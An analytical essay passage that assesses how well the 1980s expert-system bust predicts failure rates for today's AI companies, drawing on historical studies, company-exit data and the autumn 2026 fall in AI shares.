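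Budgets are the best evidence of research funding, and US federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988, when vendors were already failing. Attendance at the main American AI conference is a rougher guide. It fell 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, according to a study by the Chinese publication Beating, Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (December 2026). The title means roughly "We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles".

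Beating gives no source for the attendance figures, but the historian Thomas Haigh describes the same trend in *Between the Booms* (2024). He writes that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its low around 1999. Research probably shrank much less than attendance did. The conference had begun to feel like a trade show by 1984, so many of the people who stopped coming were presumably vendors, recruiters and curious managers. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers, though grants became harder to get and graduate students and new researchers had fewer opportunities.

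The count's link to technical progress is weaker still. Haigh argues that AI research became more varied after the bust because people had lost faith in the approaches that used to dominate. Researchers developed ways of reasoning with probabilities, IBM extended its statistical methods from speech recognition to translation, and in 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines for reading cheques. IBM did not class its speech work as AI, however. Nobody from AI won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Measuring technical progress would require tracking what the systems could do from year to year.

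The 1980s may also be a poor guide to how company failures would affect progress now. Much of the work Haigh describes took place in universities and the laboratories of large firms, so the loss of a few hundred vendors would not necessarily have disrupted it. Senator points out that researchers have since moved from universities into industry, partly because large models need so much computing equipment. If several of the main model developers failed today, research could suffer more than it did after 1987.

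### One slump or several

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh argues that the AI winter usually placed in the 1970s never happened and that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. His evidence includes the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of a large American computing society. Lecture slides by Haigh show it rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Popular histories count both a 1970s winter and the one after the expert-system boom, which makes the 1980s look like part of a regular cycle.

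*How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024) describes the later AI winter as a slump that lasted two decades. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

Beating also found only one real AI winter, in the late 1980s, when money and people left the field at the same time. Private investment in AI worldwide fell 28% between 2021 and 2023, but it has not halved in any single year since 2013. Investors did abandon particular products, but they mostly moved their money to other kinds of AI. Funding for computer vision, for example, fell by two thirds in the two years after its 2020 peak.

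If Haigh and Beating are right, there has been only one clear bust of the whole AI industry, which is too few to estimate how often AI booms end badly. At most, we can use Newquist's count and the total number of AI companies at the time to roughly estimate what share of companies disappear if there is a bust, but the chance of a bust has to be estimated from other evidence.

Even within the 1980s, a different reference class would give a different answer. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store business records in linked tables. Start-ups with close ties to universities sold both technologies at about the same time. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived. Maintenance costs held expert systems back. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. A forecaster in 1985 who chose "software start-ups from university research" as the reference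 class would have been more hopeful than one who chose "AI companies", and it would have been hard to say which was right.

### How alike the two booms are

The analogy is partly sound, because both periods had hype. Beating tried to measure that hype by collecting 239 public promises about AI that named a target year. People kept 13 of them on time, which Beating puts at about a tenth, and another 89 remained unfulfilled. But 95 of the promises concerned self-driving cars and 78 came from Elon Musk, so the results are better evidence about self-driving cars than about language models.

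Both booms also relied on a small number of buyers, and many of Symbolics' customers were in the AI business themselves. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, a commentary published by DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar loop in which the chipmaker Nvidia put $100 billion into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and promised to supply chips for its data centres. OpenAI took a 10% stake in AMD, a rival chipmaker. Much of the remaining demand comes from a few large companies. Four technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

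The hardware parallel is weaker. Cheaper rivals ruined the Lisp machine makers. Storm worries instead that newer AI chips will make the existing ones worthless, which would hurt owners of the old chips but might well enrich the company selling the new ones. Senator adds that Lisp machines were produced in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories, while some of the world's richest companies make today's AI hardware.

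The most obvious difference is revenue. AI vendors in North America took in slightly over $200 million in all of 1993, while Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They calculate that this revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years, so the surplus may not last.

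AI also has far more users now than in the 1980s, when the expert-system vendors had no mass public. Storm reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026.

Moravec called the 1980s AI boom one of that decade's "smaller speculative bubbles". Investors valued AICorp at $80 million when it went public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, raised $81.3 billion and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to Global Rift. But it had reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, roughly a thousand times what the four listed vendors in the Commerce Department's assessment lost over six years.

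The 1980s vendors relied on venture capital and defence contracts. Large technology companies now pay for much of the AI build-out themselves, which protects it from a sudden loss of interest among venture capitalists, but they and their suppliers also borrow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June 2026 and only $23 billion in September. He puts the build-out at 3.6% of US economic output, compared with 2.2% for the railroads at their peak. A bust on that scale would affect lenders far more than the end of the Lisp machine did.

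Most of these differences concern the biggest companies. A start-up that sells a small application built on another company's model may be much more like the typical vendor of 1988.

### Two larger sets of cases

Beating built its database by searching industry rankings, stock market listings, lists of dead companies and research reports for important firms in each wave of AI since the 1950s. It recorded their funding, valuations and fates. The table shows how many of the firms had exited and what share of those exits were acquisitions or mergers.

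| Period of exit | Exits | Share acquired or merged |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | 25 | 60% |
| 2010–2019 | 35 | 83% |
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 77% |
| Since 2023 | 97 | 70% |

With only 25 early exits, the difference between 60% and 70% means little. Chance alone could produce 60% if the true share were anywhere from about 41% to 77%. For Newquist's 300 companies, that range would mean between about 70 and 180 failures. Even this is too precise, because Beating chose prominent companies, which probably find buyers more easily than obscure consultancies do, and the 25 exits come from several decades, not just the 1980s.

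The meaning of an acquisition has also changed. Since 2024, some large companies have licensed a start-up's technology and hired its founders without buying the company. Google did this with the chatbot company Character.ai in August 2024, for about $2.7 billion. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. One count could list it as an acquisition in 2024 and another as a failure in 2026. Neither label would quite describe the outcome for the investors whom Google's payment rewarded. Beating includes such deals when it reports that other firms absorbed 19 of the 21 generative-AI application companies that exited.

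William Gildea's study, which he and Nathan Warren summarise, looks at technologies instead of companies. Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical build-out, such as British bicycle manufacturing in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. About three in four of these booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

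This is a better starting point than Newquist's count for estimating the chance of a bust, because it includes booms that ended well. It also suits the present boom, in which so much of the money is going into data centres. But the summary doesn't define a boom or a bust, and the result could depend heavily on both definitions. It also gives no rate of company exits. The expert-system boom, which was mainly about software, might not qualify for Gildea's sample.

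Other historical comparisons support the same conclusion. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study in which 37 of 51 innovations (73%) from the 19th and 20th centuries led to bubbles. The two studies probably share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) prefers canals, railroads, electrification and fibre-optic cable as precedents. He argues that investors in these usually lost a great deal, even where the canals or cables stayed useful.

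### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors sold shares heavily in early November 2026. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" on 5 November in shares tied to building AI data centres. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Taiwan's main index had its largest ever fall in points, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

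The selling continued on 16 November, when the Nasdaq lost another 2.5% and Nvidia 4.12%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). Nvidia had a problem of its own, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. NPR reported his return a week later. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offering price.

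A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as an exit. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn and can change in an afternoon, whereas a company exits once, often years after its trouble starts. EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026) that Nvidia's shares lost 26% in November up to the 28th, although its latest quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier. Companies can also fail while share prices are high. According to Puri (2026), in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October, the same month that Nvidia's shares reached a record. Share prices also cover only listed companies, and many of Newquist's 300 were probably private.

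### Steps for a defensible use

Suppose someone wants to use the 300 companies to estimate how many of today's AI start-ups would fail over eight years if the boom ended in a bust.

1. **Name the outcome.** Here it is closure or bankruptcy within eight years. A forecast of share prices or research budgets needs different data.
2. **Choose the reference class.** The AI vendors of the 1980s are a fair match for small companies selling AI tools and services to businesses. They are a poor match for Nvidia or Anthropic.
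3. **Supply a denominator.** A total of 400 to 600 companies gives an exit share of 50% to 75%. A textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes refers to "hundreds of companies" by 1988, which is vague but compatible.
4. **Separate acquisitions.** If they made up between a third and 60% of the exits, 120 to 200 companies failed.
5. **Give a range.** Dividing those failures by 400 to 600 companies gives a failure share of 20% to 50%. If there were really 1,000 companies, it could be as low as 12%.
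6. **Adjust for present conditions, and show the adjustment.** Beating's figure for exits since 2023 suggests that buyers might absorb 70% of the companies that exit. With the same exit share of 50% to 75%, failures would then be about 15% to 23%. Scarcer credit could push the figure back up, since it would hurt start-ups and their potential buyers at the same time.
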